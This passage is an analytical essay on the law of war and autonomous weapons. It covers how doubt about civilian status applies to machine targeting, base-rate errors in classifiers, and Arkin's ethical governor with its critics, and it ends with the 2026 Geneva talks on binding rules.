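| 41 | Spare anyone who is in your power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is too badly hurt to defend themselves | Gestures, injuries, and whether the person is still fighting |
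| 50 | Treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt | Whether the person belongs to the enemy's forces |
| 52 | In case of doubt, presume that a house, school or place of worship has no military use | What people are doing inside |
| 57 | Do everything feasible to verify the target, and keep harm to civilians to a minimum | Who and what is near the target |

A person's protection can change within seconds. An attacker may shoot a civilian only while that civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands gains protection at once. Article 41 also covers anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, so failing to recognize this is not always an excuse.

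The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes the treaties that govern war and publishes guidance on them. Its *Civilian person* defines a civilian in a war between states as anyone who doesn't belong to the armed forces or take part in a *levée en masse*, a spontaneous uprising against an invader. In a civil war, a civilian is anyone who belongs to neither the state's forces nor an organised armed group. Both definitions depend on membership, which a camera can't record.

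### How lawyers interpret doubt

When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the available information. It added that the presumption doesn't override the commander's duty to protect his own troops. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what an attacker could reasonably believe with the information he had. Under ICRC guidance from 2009, attackers should be as certain as the circumstances reasonably allow, which may be less certain than a criminal court would require. The US Defense Department used to deny that customary law contained such a presumption, but in 2023 it added one to its Law of War Manual.

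None of these readings gives a percentage. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) explain in *Out of the Loop* that the law of war has to balance military necessity against humanity. A soldier under fire can't check as much as a staff planning an air strike for next week. In *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, ICRAC, a committee that campaigns for robot arms control, accepts that the law can't demand perfection from machines or forbid commanders to take any risk of a mistake. It expects the dispute to be about how much risk is acceptable. A weapon that compares a confidence figure with a threshold needs a specific number, so somebody has to choose one, which raises all the philosophical problems of probability cut-offs.

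Courts judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time. This principle, the Rendulic Rule, is named after Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to follow him. An American tribunal acquitted him on that charge. Wood infers that the law requires less of attackers who have less information. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a wounded man scream, but a pilot strafing the same trench can't, so the infantryman has to spare people whom the pilot may lawfully hit.

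Applied to machines, this could reward bad sensors, because the less a weapon detects, the fewer people it "should" recognise as wounded. Article 57 creates the opposite incentive because it covers the choice of weapon. A commander who could have sent a weapon with a better camera may have broken the law before the chosen one took off. Wood relies on this too when he argues that a weapon's limits determine where and when a commander may use it.

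### Clothing, heat and movement

Uniforms help identify combatants in a war between regular armies, and Wood reports that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform. But medics, chaplains and wounded soldiers also wear uniforms, and the law protects them. Insurgents often dress like civilians, and where the state has collapsed, civilians may carry the same rifles as the fighters.

Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, suggests how a weapon might identify soldiers without uniforms. It could treat any body-sized heat source as a soldier if it is within half a metre of a radar echo typical of a firearm. This would work well in some places, but it would also pick out a farmer with a shotgun, or a child standing next to a soldier. *Targeting people* (2019), by the British non-profit Article 36, calls such signals "proxy indicators" because the weapon responds to a shape or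 gesture that stands in for the person's status as a soldier or civilian.

Movement is no better as evidence of who is a civilian. Someone digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or repairing a drain. Wood's list of hostile acts that are hard to detect includes keeping lookout, directing mortar fire by mobile phone and carrying supplies, all of which look like ordinary activities from the air.

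A weapon can select the wrong target even when it looks for equipment rather than people. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, describes the Israeli Harpy, which circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database and dives at the radar if the signal isn't friendly. The Harpy can't distinguish a radar beside an anti-aircraft battery from one on the roof of a school.

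### Surrender as an act of communication

Sparrow argues that surrender is harder to recognise than a rifle because it consists of intentions. People who surrender intend to stop fighting and put themselves in the enemy's hands. They also intend the enemy to notice this, and to make it so plain that only a negligent enemy would miss it. Philosophers call such an act *performative* because, if the intention is sincere, giving the signal itself changes a lawful target into a protected person, much as saying "I promise" makes a promise.

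Surrender signals vary between countries and kinds of unit. For example, an aircraft can waggle its wings and a ship can lower its flag. Some people also fake surrender to gain an advantage, a war crime called *perfidy*. If a weapon always broke off its attack when someone raised their hands, enemy troops could raise them whenever it appeared and go back to fighting when it left. If it were programmed to ignore a second surrender from the same unit, it would kill people who meant it.

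Sparrow adds in a footnote that a drone can't take prisoners. Soldiers who surrender to one, with no human troops nearby to detain them, would be entitled to rejoin the war after a reasonable time. Their enemies might then come to treat every surrender to a machine as a trick.

Wood replies that Article 41 protects people who *clearly* express an intention to surrender, so no one has to infer hidden intentions. Laying down a weapon and raising both hands is a visible pattern that some existing weapons recognise, and it leaves the person unable to shoot. This answers much of Sparrow's worry about intentions in a daylight encounter at close range. It is a weaker answer when a man raises his hands behind a wall, in smoke, or towards a drone 500 metres up that he can hear but not see, because even a perfectly clear signal may not reach the sensor.

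### Why most of the people flagged may be civilians

Suppose 10,000 people live in a district and 1 in 50 of them is a fighter. A classifier correctly identifies 95% of the fighters and 95% of the civilians.

| | Fighters | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Living in the district | 200 | 9,800 |
| Flagged as fighters | 190 | 490 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,310 |

The classifier flags 680 people, and 490 of them (72%) are civilians. It wrongly flags only a small share of civilians, but there are 49 civilians for every fighter. The next table shows how the share of flagged people who are civilians changes with the *base rate*, which is the share of fighters in the population.

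| Fighters in the population | Right 95% of the time | Right 99% | Right 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 32% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 50 | 72% | 33% | 4.7% |
| 1 in 500 | 96% | 83% | 33% |

Raising the confidence that the software displays doesn't solve the problem. If engineers trained and calibrated the classifier on images in which half the people were fighters, 95% of the people it labeled "fighter, 95%" in those images would be fighters, but in the district only 28% would be. If the software displayed 99.7% instead, the commander would have a more persuasive number, but the same 680 people would be flagged.

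Additional evidence helps, provided it is independent. If a second, equally accurate classifier independently checks the 680, about 88% of those it also flags as fighters will be fighters. A third independent check raises the figure to 99.3% for those all three flag. Independent evidence usually has to come from another angle, another kind of sensor or a much later moment.

Another remedy is to change who gets checked. In wars where fighters wear no uniform, Wood thinks the law often requires soldiers to hold fire until somebody takes part in the violence. If the weapon checks only people who are firing, and nine in ten of those are fighters, the same 95% classifier would be wrong about fewer than 1 in 100 of the people it flags. But the weapon would also spare the lookout and the man burying the bomb until there was better evidence. A civilian defending his home from looters would still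 be at risk.

The same arithmetic applies to human soldiers. A soldier who is right 95% of the time and shoots everyone he suspects will also kill mostly civilians. But he sees a few dozen people in a day, while software can screen a whole district in minutes, and every copy of it makes the same mistakes. In a war, the base rate, meaning the share of people who are fighters, is also a guess. If staff officers believe half the men in a district are fighters when only 1 in 50 is, they will think a flagged man is 95% certain to be a fighter.

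### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to build the law into the weapon. In 2009, with money from the US Army, he and his colleagues described a prototype called an *ethical governor*, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The weapon's ordinary software proposes an attack, and the governor decides whether to let it through:

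1. It compares the certainty that the target is what the software takes it for with a threshold that operators set before the mission.
2. It checks the attack against every active prohibition, some from the law of war and some from the orders for that mission. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether any order actually requires force against this kind of target. If none does, the weapon holds fire.
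4. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. If even the best option does more damage than the target's importance allows, it blocks the attack.

In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, the drone found a convoy between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor chose a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill anyone in the taxi. Arkin's team invented the blast radii and the table of acceptable damage for the demonstration.

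The governor depends on perception in the first step. Once the certainty passes the threshold, the later steps treat the identification as a fact. In the district with 1 fighter in 50, software that wrongly reported 95% certainty would pass a threshold of 90%. The governor would then apply the law to somebody who was probably a civilian as if that person were a fighter. Arkin acknowledges in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that telling combatants from non-combatants is among the "daunting problems remaining".

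His best argument is that a machine doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier who hesitates may die, so he has a reason to shoot first. The threshold formula for braking shows how much this matters. Let K be the harm of killing a civilian and S the harm of sparing a fighter. Shooting has the lower expected harm only if the probability that the person is a fighter is above K ÷ (K + S). Suppose K is 10. If a spared fighter may kill the soldier, S might also be 10, and the threshold is 50%. If the fighter can only wreck a robot, S might be 1, and the threshold rises to 91%. After two independent checks in the district, the probability is 88%, so the soldier would shoot but the robot would wait for a third check.

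This fits the law well. Britain's reading of the doubt rule allows for a commander's duty to protect his troops, and that duty matters little when no troops are in danger. The argument weakens if the robot is escorting a patrol, because S then includes the soldiers' lives. It also assumes that armies will program their weapons to accept losses. And a drone with ten minutes of battery left can't wait long.

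Arkin also expects machines to avoid some human failings. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property needlessly, and 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. People under stress also tend to fit new information into what they already expect. Arkin mentions the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

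The *Vincennes* is good evidence for Arkin's argument because the sensor data were right and the people misread them. The survey is weaker evidence because it measures cruelty and attitudes, and does not provide a rate of honest misidentification to compare with a machine's.

### Sharkey's and Sparrow's replies

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics, objects that the governor has no sensors of its own and relies on systems that other people have yet to build. By itself, he writes, it couldn't tell "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank" apart. He thinks robots lack adequate sensors, common sense about the battlefield and a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could turn into code, since the protocol defines civilians only as people who are not combatants.

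Parts of Sharkey's argument are out of date. He thought machines might achieve limited visual discrimination in narrow conditions within 50 years, and they did so much sooner. Modern classifiers also don't need a written definition of a civilian, because they learn from examples that people have labelled. Uniformed soldiers are easy to label correctly, but the label for a man in ordinary clothes comes from an intelligence officer's judgement, and a network trained on wrong judgements will repeat them.

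Sharkey also separates the easy problem of proportionality, choosing the bomb that does the least damage, from the hard one, deciding whether to attack at all. Software already helps with the easy problem. But even if it reduces the deaths at a school from 200 children to 50, the attack may still be an outrage. The governor handles the decision to attack with a table that people have to fill in.

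He disputes how Arkin compares machines with humans on error. Machines don't become "humane" because they feel no anger, he argues, any more than a thermostat becomes ethical when a court makes a care home install it. People make the moral decision in both cases. He also fears that when a robot kills the wrong person, the commander, programmer and manufacturer will be able to blame one another.

Sparrow takes human error more seriously as a benchmark and considers three standards a machine might have to meet. The first is how soldiers actually behave, including the careless ones. The second is the behavior of a soldier who makes every reasonable effort to check for surrender. The third is near-perfection, because people who have surrendered have a right to complete protection and there is no obvious limit to how good a machine could get. Anyone who only wants fewer deaths should accept the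 first. Sparrow thinks that those who believe soldiers owe something to each person who surrenders should insist on at least the second, since sending a robot doesn't reduce what they owe.

The second standard seems the right minimum, since the first would let an army with undisciplined troops use worse machines than its better-behaved enemy could. But the second standard is hard to test, because armies don't record how often conscientious soldiers miss a surrender.

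He also considers having the weapon request a human's permission. If it does so only when its confidence is low, no human will check the cases where its confidence is high but it is wrong. If it does so every time, it can't work when the enemy jams its radio link, and it loses the speed that armies want. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow grants that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged. One of his examples is submarine warfare, where there are hardly any civilian submarines to confuse with an enemy's. Even there, he thinks that leaving the killing to a machine fails to respect the enemy's humanity, an objection that better sensors wouldn't remove.

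### A drone that mistakes mops for rifles

Wood uses a hypothetical case to argue that an error-prone weapon can be lawful, and sometimes obligatory. An enemy command centre in a city usually has five to ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it sometimes misidentifies a mop as a rifle or a telephone receiver as a pistol. If the target is important enough to justify the bomb, Article 57 requires the commander to use the drone instead.

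A critic could object that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, while the drone picks her out and shoots her. Wood replies that only people carry out attacks in the legal sense. The commander directs both weapons at the command centre, and the drone merely executes a process, as a guided missile does.

The drone is clearly better on the numbers he gives. But the commander has to know in advance that it will kill three to five civilians and not fifteen, which requires testing how it classifies cleaners with mops in similar light. The comparison also assumes that the commander would otherwise have dropped the bomb. If he would have called off the attack because of the office building next door, using the drone adds deaths. Cheap, precise weapons make that situation more likely.

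### Bad data and the World Central Kitchen convoy

*Known Unknowns* (2021), which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines how data problems can make military systems fail. The data may be incomplete, of poor quality, deliberately false or different from the system's training data. Smoke, damage, jamming and deception make these problems common in war. Developers can foresee that such failures will happen, but not when or how. The ICRC is also worried about unpredictability. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and on those that target people.

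People also make fatal mistakes with incomplete data. On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drones hit three cars in Gaza one after another, killing seven aid workers from the charity World Central Kitchen. The Israeli military reported within days that the charity had cleared its route in advance, but that the details had not reached the team controlling the drones. The logos on the car roofs didn't show up on the drone's camera in the dark. The team had earlier seen a gunman on one of the aid trucks, and then mistook a bag someone was carrying for a gun. Mark Binskin, a retired air chief marshal who reviewed the case for the Australian government, also found serious failures to follow procedure.

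Neither account attributes the strike to AI. People interpreted the video and decided to fire. Their mistake was still the one in Wood's example, with a bag instead of a mop. Better image recognition might not have prevented it, because the video may not have contained enough detail. The most useful information, the approved aid route, was in a file. A governor that blocked attacks on such routes could have stopped the strike, which supports Arkin's case, but only if someone had entered the route.

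### The Geneva decision

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

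The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed task shrank during the final week.

| When | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
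| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A group of government experts will draft the text in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, defended the result as a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Three days later, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric (2026, *ICRC president*), told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

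If the experts' text only codifies Article 50, each army would still choose its own threshold for doubt about who is a civilian. A ban on targeting people would remove most of the base-rate problem, because civilians resemble insurgents more often than civilian objects resemble tanks. Some civilian objects do resemble tanks, such as the heavy construction vehicles Wood mentions, and a tank crew can also surrender. Limits on where and for how long a weapon may search would also help by keeping it away from places where nearly everyone is a civilian.

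Løvold expects states that want binding rules to pursue them outside the convention. Governments did this with the treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States and Russia joined neither.
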